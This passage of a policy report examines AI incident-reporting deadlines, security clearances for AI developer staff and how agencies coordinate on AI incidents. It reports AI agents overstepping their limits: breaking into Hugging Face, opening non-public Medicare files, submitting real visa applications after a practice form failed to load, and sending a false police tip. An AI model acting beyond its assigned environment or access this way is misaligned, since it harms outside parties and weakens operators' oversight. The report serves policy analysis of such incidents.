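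Their criticism is convincing, but their general test could be as hard to apply as the one it replaces. An engineer on a night shift cannot easily judge what would surprise the government. A simpler rule would require a report whenever an agent reaches a system outside the environment its operator assigned to it, since this can usually be checked in network logs. GovAI similarly proposes covering near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use.

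### A proposal for notice within 24 hours

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a three-phase regime and tries to define what counts as an incident before one occurs.

1. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. For example, it might claim that the model cannot help someone without security training to attack the power grid, and cite a trial in which novices did no better with the model than without it. After release, any event that weakens a claim in the case is an incident.
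2. The developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, with a brief account of the events, their effects and its response. The agency coordinates emergency containment if necessary.
3. Once the immediate danger has passed, the agency can investigate using the developer's records and access to the model. It can then require all relevant developers to strengthen their defences.

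Ortega illustrates this with criminals who use a model to write convincing fraudulent emails to employees of an electricity grid operator. The developer had claimed that its safeguards would prevent this, so the discovery weakens its case. The developer phones the agency six hours after the discovery, and the agency warns the grid operator. Twenty days after the report, when the danger is over, investigators begin looking for the trick that got past the developer's filter. They eventually make developers test future models against it.

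This approach lets employees compare an event with a list of claims their company has already made. But a company that makes fewer claims will have fewer incidents to report. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency could review each case before release. He does not say how much an event must weaken a claim before it must be reported, and a company's lawyers would probably focus on that question.

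Ortega's plan would also have only partly covered the Hugging Face attack, because it applies to models that the public can use. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been released a few days earlier, so the attack might have weakened claims in its case. The other was unreleased and would not have had a case. Ortega notes that developers could also write cases for models they use internally, and the events of 2026 are a strong reason to require them.

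### How far the analogies hold

Ortega justifies each phase by comparing AI with nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. He argues that similar reporting rules should suit all four fields because the worst accidents in each could kill thousands of people within months. When he wrote in March 2025, he did not think AI systems posed such a threat yet, but he expected them to soon. Even if he was right, similar worst cases show only that AI deserves equally serious rules, and the same rules may not work for it.

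Nuclear power supports the case for reporting near misses. In 2024 an American plant reported that a secondary containment structure had not worked for eight hours, even though there was no sign of a meltdown. The operator knew what to report because the regulator lists specific events, such as an emergency cooling system switching on. Such a list suits reactors because they have a fixed set of safety systems whose purpose engineers understand. AI developers have fewer such systems and change them more often, so a comparable list would need constant revision.

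The nuclear regulator has also been slow. Ortega cites the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which did not lead to new fire safety rules until 1980.

GovAI wants reporting rules to specify which data developers must preserve, because an AI agent can break into a network without anyone noticing, and the developer may delete the relevant logs before it starts looking. Aviation accidents are usually obvious, and airlines must notify investigators immediately. Investigators can then recover the wreckage and the flight recorders.

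The power to demand changes after an incident is useful only if the changes address its cause. Ortega's aviation examples include one that did not. After a Colgan Air crash killed 50 people in 2009, the United States raised the minimum experience for most airline co-pilots to 1,500 flight hours, although both pilots in the crash had already flown more than that.

Biology offers the closest parallel, because an organism that escapes a laboratory resembles an agent that escapes a test environment. Ortega reports that laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours when an organism escapes containment, even if nobody falls ill. Escape is a clear trigger that does not require anyone to predict harm. However, this requirement generally binds only institutions that receive federal funding for such research. Frontier developers rely mostly on private money, so the government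 would need a different way to enforce a similar rule on them.

### The Medicare case and late discovery

An incident in Australia made a weakness in all these deadlines obvious. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on the online portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident.

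The table applies each deadline to this case. OpenAI learned of the event sometime in August, so each deadline has a range of possible dates. The calculation assumes that OpenAI recognized the event as reportable on the day it learned of it, which makes the rules look faster than they might be in practice.

| Deadline | Where it comes from | Report due | Days after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Ortega; SB 53 for imminent danger | 2 August to 1 September | 45 to 75 |
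| 2 days | EU code, critical infrastructure | 3 August to 2 September | 46 to 76 |
| 72 hours | RAISE Act; the 2022 cyber act | 4 August to 3 September | 47 to 77 |
| 4 business days | Securities rule | 6 August to 4 September | 49 to 78 |
| 5 days | EU code, cybersecurity breach | 6 August to 5 September | 49 to 79 |
| 10 days | EU code, death | 11 August to 10 September | 54 to 84 |
| 15 days | SB 53; EU code, other serious harm | 16 August to 15 September | 59 to 89 |

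The EU Act itself requires notice "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. OpenAI's notice on 10 September would have missed every deadline of five days or less. It would have met the 15-day deadline only if OpenAI had learned of the event on or after 26 August.

These are only illustrations, because most of the rules would not have applied. Nobody is known to have been injured, the securities rule covers listed companies, and Australia is outside the jurisdiction of every authority in the first table. The AI laws in that table don't require a developer to notify the victim, so even a report made on time might have gone to California or EU authorities but not to the Australian government.

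The larger problem is that even the strictest deadline would have left Australia uninformed for at least 45 days, because OpenAI did not know that anything had happened until 44 to 74 of the 84 days had passed. A deadline that runs from discovery cannot shorten that delay. It may even lengthen it by discouraging companies from searching their logs carefully, since those that do will find more incidents and face more deadlines.

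Other companies have had the same problem. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company took 72 days to detect it, according to TechRadar. It told the police in early October. A deadline of 24 hours after detection would have made the report perhaps a week earlier. The same article reports roughly 30 unauthorized actions by AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half affected an outside party. The Mitiga executive counts more than 80 such cases in all but does not list them.

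A rule could deal with late discovery by requiring developers to search for incidents. If OpenAI had needed to review an agent's logs within seven days and report any breach within 72 hours, Australia could have heard by 28 June. However, a review could miss a breach when many agents each take thousands of actions. Another approach, used in American health privacy rules, is to treat a breach as discovered on the day the organization would have known of it through reasonable diligence, so failing to look does not delay the deadline.

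Victims can also report incidents, and they sometimes notice them first. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, five days before OpenAI said publicly that its agents were responsible. The federal guidance advises developers to set up channels for outsiders to report problems, and CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, has proposed letting the public report AI incidents in addition to requiring reports from companies. Victims often cannot tell whose agent attacked them, so a public reporting channel would work better if developers gave their agents traceable identifiers.

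### The visa applications and the Force's planned system

The Super Intelligence Force began working on incident reports because of an episode at Anthropic. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports 20 visa applications in total, one in May and 19 in August. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. It said its systems had not been compromised.

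Anthropic itself told the department and published an account in October. Under the federal guidance published a week later, this looks like a control incident, because the model left the environment its operator had told it to work in. It would be hard to fit into the state definition of a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and there is no public sign that the model tried to deceive Anthropic.

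The case also shows why a single harmless event can be worth reporting. If Anthropic had noticed the application in May and fixed the practice form, it might have prevented the 19 in August. The State Department could also have watched for similar submissions from other companies' agents.

The Force responded by declaring that AI companies must report incidents immediately and repair any harm. It called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but did not explain how to check compliance. It also does not seem to have said whether companies must report immediately after an incident happens or immediately after its discovery, a difference of several weeks in the Medicare case.

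Clayton was just as firm on television, saying that companies are responsible if their products hack a website and that the public wants to know that the government is "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He used the visa case to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting. In the same interview, he said that the government needed a candid dialogue with the companies. He may find it hard to police the companies and also have that dialogue, since people are rarely candid with officials who are deciding whether to charge them.

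According to Stan, the permanent system that Emil Michael's committee is designing should cover jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) as well as breaches and hacks. CNA noted that by 12 November Michael could report progress on national standards for AI developers. However, the Force has not published a form, a deadline or a definition. On 4 November Michael promised that the Force would publish all the laws that apply to AI developers within a week or two. The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports his fear that otherwise "535 legislators" would write a regulation that could kill the industry.

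Until the system exists, developers can follow the federal guidance by meeting their legal duties, sharing information on control incidents and near misses with CAISI and the NSA, and, where appropriate, telling the public as early as feasible (The Vanguard USA, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). In September, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). But if each company writes its own definitions, officials will struggle to compare incidents across companies.

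Congress could replace this mixture with one national rule. A bill called the FRONTIER Act would combine incident reporting with independent audits and override some state laws, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Replacing the state rules would help only if the federal definition of an incident were broader than the states' definitions.

### When a report becomes evidence

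Developers have good reason to worry about who will see their reports. The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November to organize criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that the task force will also be the department's main point of contact with Clayton's Force. A report sent to Michael's committee could therefore reach prosecutors, as well as Ferguson, whose FTC can sue the company. The department may never use a report to bring a case, but a developer's lawyers have to consider the possibility.

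The Force's proposal for 12 months of liability relief may not solve this, because accounts differ on who would get the relief. Shorouk News, relaying Bloomberg, describes an incentive for AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes protection for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed, and CNA's account also concerns operators of critical infrastructure. If Geller is right, a hospital would get relief after an AI agent broke into its systems, but the agent's developer might not.

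The 2015 act that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was also due to expire again in December, CNA reported.

In 2024, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggested a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for developers who take part in a reporting system, combined with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. GovAI would start with a pilot scheme. Both ideas resemble a system that American aviation has used since 1976. Pilots who make a mistake can report it to NASA within ten days, and the aviation regulator will then usually waive the penalty if the mistake was not deliberate. The protection excludes crimes and accidents, and NASA removes names before anyone else sees the reports.

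That system works partly because NASA cannot punish pilots. CAISI could fill this role for AI, since it has technical staff and no power to fine anyone. The Force is a poor choice because its vice chairs include the head of the FTC. The protection should also be narrow. If a developer reports that its agent broke into a hospital's network, the law could bar the hospital from using the report in court but still let it sue with evidence from its own network. Otherwise a company could escape responsibility for serious harm by reporting it first.

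## Security clearances and access to classified warnings

Intelligence agencies often classify the government's warnings to AI developers, so a developer may employ nobody who can lawfully read a warning about its own network. The standard remedy is to get security clearances for some of its staff, but that takes most of a year and rules out many of the people who know the systems best.

A council would normally rely on agencies to grant clearances. In the United States, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, makes 85% of federal national security clearance decisions, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025). The Director of National Intelligence sets the policy that agencies follow. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) lists the four officials who lead vetting reform. Two of them,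 Jay Clayton and Scott Kupor, also help lead the Super Intelligence Force. The Force's chair has authority over clearances, though the Force itself has no known authority over them.

A council that cannot grant clearances could still find an agency to sponsor people at AI companies, press DCSA to handle their cases first, and decide which posts need a clearance. Choosing the posts may be the most useful of these, because the agency that issues a warning seldom knows which engineer could act on it, and the company, which does know its engineers, seldom knows what the warning contains.

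### How a person gets an American clearance

1. An agency or a company sponsors the person, since nobody can apply alone. At a contractor, the company decides which employees need access, as the recruitment guide *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance* explains.
2. The person fills in a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and crimes. Investigators reject about 3% of submissions for faults such as missing fingerprints, and each rejection takes an average of 12.5 days to sort out.
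3. Investigators check the answers against records. For the higher levels they also interview employers, neighbours, friends and relatives.
4. An adjudicator judges the results against 13 guidelines, which cover allegiance, foreign influence, finances, drug use, criminal conduct and eight other subjects.
5. The person signs a secrecy agreement and can then see classified information, subject to the need-to-know rule. An engineer at OpenAI with a Top Secret clearance would have no automatic right to read a warning about Anthropic.
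6. Automated checks look for new problems, such as an arrest, for as long as the person holds the clearance.

The adjudicator weighs the whole record, so one problem doesn't necessarily disqualify an applicant. Somebody who used cannabis as a student and admits it has a much better chance than somebody who lies about it. But any remaining doubt counts against the applicant. At AI companies, the guidelines on foreign influence and drugs are likely to cause the most trouble. In its report *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the Institute for Law & AI warns that the drug rules may disqualify or discourage people from places like Silicon Valley.

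Continuous checks of clearance holders have almost entirely replaced reinvestigations every few years. They find problems sooner but create a lot of work. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that open investigations arising from alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. An unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new contract, and companies complain that nobody can tell them how long it will take to resolve, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances.

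If an adjudicator intends to deny a clearance to a contractor's employee, the employee gets a written statement of the reasons and can answer it, ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, and then go to an appeal board. Federal employees have a similar procedure inside their own agency. The courts rarely help after that. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that judges should not normally second-guess an agency's view of who is a risk. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) agreed in 2014 to review how agencies revoke clearances but had not finished by October 2026, according to *The Review ODNI Agreed to in 2014 Is Still Not Done* (2026), from the blog Bureaucracy Times.

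### Facility clearances and foreign owners

A contractor's staff generally cannot use their clearances until the company has a facility clearance, an official decision that the company and its premises may hold classified information. The National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101* describes the procedure. A government agency or a contractor that already has a facility clearance must sponsor the company. Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, the company has 20 days to submit its ownership chart, a security agreement, a certificate of foreign interests and a list of its key managers. The senior managers on that list need their own clearances before DCSA can finish processing the facility clearance.

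The sponsor requirement is a problem for AI companies. The sponsor must show that the company needs classified information for a specific contract, and *Getting a Facility Clearance* lists the lack of a genuine need as one of the most common reasons DCSA rejects requests. A developer that only wants warnings about foreign hackers may have no such contract. The Department of Homeland Security has a separate programme that sponsors people at critical infrastructure companies without such a contract, usually at the Secret level. A council could ask the department to extend this programme to frontier developers, which would probably be quicker than creating a new kind of clearance.

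DCSA also looks for foreign ownership, control or influence. Companies must report on the certificate any foreign owner of 5% or more of a class of shares, as well as foreign directors, debts and income. If a foreign investor has only a small stake, a board resolution that keeps the investor away from classified work may be enough. If a foreign company controls the business, government-approved American citizens may have to run its classified part. This matters for the leading AI companies because SoftBank of Japan is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, and funds from the Gulf states have invested in several American developers.

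A company must report significant changes in foreign ownership within 30 days. At a meeting in March, an industry representative asked DCSA for more time to report, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *NISPPAC Public Meeting Report* (2026). Developers that raise money every few months would have to file such reports often.

In its strategic plan, DCSA (2026) aims to complete 90% of facility clearances and foreign ownership reviews within 14 days of receiving the paperwork, and the rest within 30. Measures to reduce foreign influence should take another 45 days on average. These targets are linked to a computer system that will not be fully working until late 2027. For now, the agency says on its website that it "is unable to provide a timeline due to many variables".

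### How long a clearance takes

The table combines figures that DCSA presented to contractors, as reported by ClearanceJobs, with figures from the Performance Accountability Council. The council's "Secret" and "Top Secret" figures also include some other posts of similar sensitivity.

| What the figure covers | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Whole process for contractors' staff, all cases | 197 days | 243 days |
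| Whole process across government, fastest 90% of cases, January to March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
| DCSA's investigation alone, all cases, April to June 2026 | 57 days | 82 days |
| Early decision that lets somebody start work, April to June 2026 | 11 days | 24 days |
| Official target for the whole process | 40 days | 75 days |

The first two rows differ partly because the second leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, which greatly lowers the average. An AI company should use the first row for planning, since its employees would go through the contractors' process and it cannot assume their cases will be quick.

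Waiting times have fallen. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that the fastest 90% of Top Secret cases took an average of 206 days in early 2025 and 148 days a year later, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. DCSA's backlog fell from 259,000 cases in mid-2024 to 101,000 in early 2026, but rose to 121,000 by June. The supplement to the same report puts the June backlog at more than 152,000 without explaining the difference.

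Other official figures have similar problems. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* notes that the accountability council first put the average for Secret clearances in late 2025 at 104 days, then three months later revised it to 92 without mentioning the change. GAO also cites a 2023 review of seven intelligence organizations, several of which did not record their processing times accurately.

DCSA says that AI is cutting background checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Even if that is right, it would shorten only the investigation, which takes 97 of the 243 days for a contractor's Top Secret clearance. The other 146 days would remain, including 126 for the adjudicator's decision.

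The government also has trouble getting clearances for its own staff. CISA, which would pass many warnings on to companies, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### A worked example: one post at all hours

Suppose a developer wants an engineer with a Top Secret clearance in a secure room day and night, ready to read a warning and cut off access to the model weights. A week has 168 hours. If each engineer works 40 hours and spends a fifth of that time on leave, ill or in training, the post needs:

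168 ÷ (40 × 0.8) = 5.25

The company therefore needs six people. Having engineers take turns on call at home would be cheaper, but the one on call would have to drive to the secure room to read a Top Secret message, because nobody may read one at home.

The wait for these six people depends mostly on what the company has already done.

| Starting point | Approximate wait |
|---|---|
| The company has a facility clearance and hires people who already hold Top Secret clearances | Days if the same department handles the transfer, but possibly weeks or months between agencies |
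| The company has a facility clearance and its engineers get interim clearances | About 24 days, if contractors' cases move as fast as those of agencies |
| The company has a facility clearance and its engineers wait for full clearances | 243 days on average |
| The company has nothing, and its engineers apply only after its managers have their clearances | 486 days, or 16 months |

The last row is a cautious estimate, because DCSA may be able to process some engineers and managers together. The row for interim clearances is optimistic, because these clearances follow different rules for contractors and usually don't give access to the compartments that hold the most sensitive intelligence.

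The average clearance time also understates how long a whole team will take. Suppose each engineer has a 60% chance of finishing within 243 days, independently of the others. The chance that all six finish in time is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If the company nominated 12 people, the chance that at least six would finish in time would be about 84%. However, federal rules require contractors to request only as many clearances as they need and not to build up a "cache" of cleared employees. A council could persuade the sponsoring agency that round-the-clock cover requires more nominees than posts.

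### Citizenship

Only American citizens can get a full clearance. The best-known count of foreign AI talent, by the think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers who had papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth of researchers working at American institutions, only 37% had earned their first degree in the United States, while 38% had earned it in China. A first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, because many of them have since become American. Chinese researchers also tend to stay. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 were still there.

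The effect on the example company could be severe. Suppose 40 of its engineers understand the weight storage well enough to act on a warning. If half are citizens, 20 remain, and if a quarter of those decline or would probably fail the checks, 15 remain. Nominating 12 would take most of them, and the company would be asking those 12 to spend many nights in a secure room instead of doing their normal jobs.

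An exception called a Limited Access Authorization lets a foreign citizen with rare skills see specific information, up to the Secret level, when no suitable American is available. The government must also be willing to release that information to the person's home country, so the exception would seldom help an engineer with Chinese citizenship, even one who had lived in California for many years.

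In Britain, a Security Check gives regular access to Secret material, and Developed Vetting, which includes a long interview, gives access to Top Secret. As in the United States, the person needs a sponsor, but Britain has no general rule that only citizens can hold a clearance. Applicants normally need about five years' residence in the country for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, so that investigators have enough records to examine. Some posts, especially in the intelligence agencies, are open only to British citizens. Existing staff who lose a clearance can go to an independent appeals panel after their own department's procedure, but job applicants cannot.

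The British rule suggests that a government can vet people seriously without excluding every foreign citizen. The United States might find this rule hard to copy for Top Secret intelligence, because much of it comes from allies who care who sees it. The rule would be easier to copy for warnings at the Secret level.

### Warning people who have no clearance

A company under attack cannot wait 243 days, so agencies have several ways of getting a warning to people without the right clearance.

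The simplest option is a tear-line, a version of a secret report with the sources removed. The name comes from the line across the page that separated the secret report from the less sensitive text below it. Suppose an agent inside a foreign service reports that its hackers entered a developer's backup system through a maintenance contractor's account. The tear-line might read only, "Check logins to backup storage from contractors' accounts since 3 November." An engineer can act on that at once without learning that the agent exists.

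The engineer also doesn't learn how certain the agency is. That may not matter for a search of the logs, which takes little effort, but a company will hesitate to shut down a computing cluster because of one unexplained sentence. Writing a tear-line also takes time, because the agency that collected the intelligence has to approve the wording. A council could ask agencies to write one at the same time as any secret report that names a frontier developer, so that nobody has to ask for it in an emergency.

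One-time briefings provide more detail. In 2013 the FBI gave temporary clearances to scores of bank executives and briefed them about attacks on their websites, using secure video in more than 40 of its offices. Executive Order 13526 also lets the head of an agency disclose classified information to people without clearances in an emergency, when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. It is uncertain whether the theft of a model would qualify. One-time briefings suit chief executives, who can order an expensive response, better than engineers, who need to go back and check details.

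A developer can also employ a few liaison staff with clearances, who read the secret report and tell colleagues what to do. These staff need enough technical knowledge to choose the right instructions and enough authority for colleagues to follow them without an explanation. Even so, a sudden order to replace one supplier's software may reveal much of the secret. Tear-lines and liaison staff are probably still the most practical of these methods, because together they can reach foreign engineers within hours.

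### Vetting a developer's own staff

Most people with access to model weights will never need to read a classified report, but companies still have reasons to vet them because of the danger from insiders. In NSPM-11, the White House said that partnerships between security agencies and willing companies may include "assisting with personnel vetting". The memorandum does not define the phrase. It gives agencies no new legal powers and requires them to act within existing law.

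Agencies can help a company design its checks, train the people who carry them out, and describe how foreign services recruit researchers. They probably cannot freely share what their files contain about an applicant, because the Privacy Act of 1974 limits what agencies may disclose about citizens and permanent residents without their consent. Quietly hinting that a company should not hire someone would be worse, because the applicant would face something like a refused clearance with no statement of reasons and no appeal.

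Employment law also limits how the company can screen staff. Most private employers may not give lie detector tests. They also generally may not reject citizens, refugees or many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law or government contract requires it. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that its export control checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

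Nuclear power is a useful model for vetting below the clearance level. Before somebody can work unescorted in the protected area of an American reactor, the operator must verify the person's identity and work history, arrange a psychological assessment and get an FBI check of criminal records. Supervisors then watch for worrying changes in behaviour. Foreign citizens can pass this vetting. A law lets operators use the FBI's records, but AI developers do not seem to have an equivalent law, so a council that wanted such a scheme would need Congress to pass one. Congress has shown some interest. ClearanceJobs describes an intelligence bill that would have the government write an "AI Security Playbook", with advice from AI developers, covering insider threats and the protection of model weights.

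### Clearing outsiders in a crisis

The government may also need to bring in experts from AI companies, universities and research groups. The Institute for Law & AI found that even the expedited hiring routes routinely take three to six months, and each has limits. One law lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits, but not from frontier developers. Agencies can appoint consultants from any employer, but not to do work that regular employees already do. A third route, for critical needs, might take only days or a couple of weeks with good preparation, but the appointment can last no more than 60 days in a year.

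Security clearances add to the time it takes to bring in staff. The institute estimates that a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented information takes at least six months, and often a year or more. An agency that began recruiting on the first day of a crisis, and started the clearance process only after hiring, could wait well over a year for cleared staff.

Another obstacle is that AI companies often pay employees partly in stock. Criminal law forbids anyone working for the government, even for a few weeks, from taking part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, unless they get a waiver. An Anthropic engineer who owns Anthropic shares might therefore be barred from helping to investigate a theft of Anthropic's model weights, even if they were the best person to do it. The agency could prepare waivers in advance for narrow technical work, such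 as checking whether a stolen file is complete, and keep the engineer out of any decision about penalties.

The institute's main proposal is a reserve corps of cleared experts, like the one Rosen and Covino suggest. Its members would train together and serve as "special government employees", which would let them work for the government for up to 130 days a year while their normal employers keep paying them. The institute also suggests keeping contractors on retainer and using interim clearances more often.

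The AI National Security Strategic Reserve in NSPM-11 is a similar idea. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes its members as "top non-governmental experts". But the memorandum only required Kupor's personnel office to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve by 3 October, so the office could meet the deadline without creating it. The memorandum's paragraph on the reserve does not mention clearances, pay or the number of members. By early December no members, budget or recruitment scheme appeared to be public, so it would be unwise to count on the reserve in a crisis this winter. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* noted that the terms on which the government could use private-sector staff and proprietary knowledge are unclear.

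A president can grant access to classified information before the normal checks are complete. In January 2025 Trump authorized interim Top Secret access for new White House staff for up to six months while investigators did those checks. One close aide then worked there for more than a year without completing the process, according to a press report relayed by Homeland Security Newswire. The former intelligence official who wrote the Newswire article accepts that new administrations need interim access but objects to granting it without assessing the risk. The same applies to outside AI experts. Interim access for 60 days is reasonable if the investigation starts on the first day and access then ends automatically.

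### Objections to clearing AI company staff

The first objection is that if the best jobs require clearances, foreign researchers may see no future at American companies and leave for competitors abroad. This risk is serious if companies start to require clearances for anyone who works with a frontier model, but small if only a dozen people who handle warnings need them. The requirement may spread, because a security official will be blamed for a leak but not for a researcher who never applied. A published list of the posts that need a clearance would make that growth visible.

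Clearances may also discourage staff from speaking. People with access to compartmented intelligence usually agree to lifelong government review of what they write on related subjects, and the Supreme Court upheld a similar agreement with a former CIA officer in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). These agreements don't cover what an employee learns from ordinary work at the company. But a safety researcher who has both tested a model and read secret reports about it may not be sure which facts came from the reports, and it is easier to keep quiet. Companies can reduce the problem by nominating security engineers for clearances rather than the researchers who assess whether the models are safe.

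A company whose clearances depend on officials will be careful not to annoy them. In NSPM-11, the White House told national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, for reasons that include sharing threat intelligence. A developer in a dispute about how the military uses its models could therefore lose a contract, then the facility clearance that rested on it, and need an exception from the same department to keep receiving secret warnings. Defence contractors have long accepted similar dependence, but they do not usually claim to be an independent check on how the government uses their products. Sponsoring clearances without requiring a contract would reduce this dependence.

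In 2025, US officials withdrew clearances for political reasons, or at least without the usual procedure. On his first day in office, Trump revoked the clearances of about 50 former officials, most of whom had signed a letter in 2020 about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son. He later ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at several firms that had represented his opponents or employed people he disliked. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials. According to press reports, one of them was Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's AI expert.

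The closest case to a frontier developer is SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company. Chris Krebs, one of its executives, had run CISA during Trump's first term and publicly contradicted his claims about fraud in the 2020 election. In April 2025 Trump revoked Krebs's clearance and ordered agencies to suspend clearances held by others at the company. Krebs resigned a week later. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business.

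Courts have given some protection. Four law firms sued over the orders against them and won in the district court in 2025, though the government appealed. Other firms made agreements with Trump instead, promising free legal work for causes he supported. In December 2025, Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to stop applying a presidential memorandum to Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. Ali distinguished the case from *Egan* because officials had not individually assessed whether Zaid was a security risk. The ruling still allowed agencies to revoke his clearance for independent reasons through the normal procedure.

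These rulings give an AI company limited protection. Zaid waited about nine months for his, but if a developer's six cleared engineers were suspended, its most important warning might come in the first week. An official who wanted to punish the company could also give reasons specific to each engineer, which judges would be reluctant to examine. Congress could require notice, written reasons and an independent appeal before any suspension of several people at one company, with an exception of only a few days for emergencies. Agencies should also keep sending tear-lines to a company during such a dispute, since its engineers do not need clearances to read them.

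## How agencies respond together to an AI incident

Once a warning or an incident report arrives, several organizations have to act on it together, often before they agree on what has happened. The United States has a plan for this after a major cyberattack. Officials rate the incident on a severity scale. Separate leads then investigate the attacker, help the victims and supply intelligence, and a group coordinates their work. The FBI, CISA and the DNI's office are the agencies whose ordinary work is closest to these jobs.

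The three jobs can conflict. Investigators may want to watch an intruder for another day to learn who it is, while the victim wants the intruder out immediately. They can settle such disputes through the coordinating group.

This arrangement should still work when criminals use AI to attack a company. CISA said in a 30 November alert that it had responded to numerous such attacks on federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA found that AI tools let attackers work faster and reach more targets but did not change their techniques. However, Elastic, a security software company, found that attackers used stolen passwords and other credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. No group of agencies can meet that quickly, so CISA's advice to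 decide beforehand who may cut off an attack is sensible.

### Where an AI incident does not fit the plan

The plan fits less well when an AI agent acts without authorization. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes an ordinary cyber incident, in which someone attacks a computer system, from a control incident, in which the AI system itself causes the problem. The two overlap when an agent breaks into someone else's network.

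Investigators normally treat the attacker as a suspect and the victim as a helpful witness. After a control incident, the developer is the cause and also the main expert, since it holds the logs and knows how it trained the model. The FBI would need the company's engineers to explain the evidence, but the company's lawyers would worry about what the engineers might say.

The damaged systems may also belong to someone other than the developer. The developer would then have to stop its agents while the victim repaired the network they broke into. Officials would be helping the victim while most of the useful information was at the developer.

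The model may also still be running after the test in which the agents misbehaved has ended, because a developer can have many other copies working on unrelated research.

Severity is hard to rate too. A scale based only on damage would rank the July attack on Hugging Face fairly low, although every security agency needed to know that AI agents could choose a target and break into a company without human direction. A council could add a second rating for loss of control, based on whether the model is still running, whether the developer can find every copy, and how many outside systems the agents have reached.

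NIST, CAISI's parent body, plans to update its standard guidance on incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly another on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The second part would cover the incidents that fit existing response plans least well.

### Who decides at each stage

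| Stage | Who decides in the United States | What power they use |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | The developer or the victim, whichever notices first | Control of their own logs |
| Contain | The developer for its model, the victim for its network, and CISA for civilian federal agencies | Ownership, or CISA's power to give those agencies binding orders |
| Warn victims | The developer, or an agency that learns who they are | Mostly voluntary |
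| Preserve evidence | The developer and the victim, or prosecutors if they step in | Ownership, or subpoenas and search warrants |
| Investigate | The FBI for possible crimes, and the developer for the technical cause | Criminal law, or ownership |
| Restore | The developer and the victim | Ownership |
| Review | The developer and any outsiders it invites, or Congress | Agreement, or congressional subpoenas |

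Companies make most of these decisions. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams usually lead the response, and government agencies join in serious cases. The forum is an industry group that represents such developers, but its account of current practice seems right, judging by the table.

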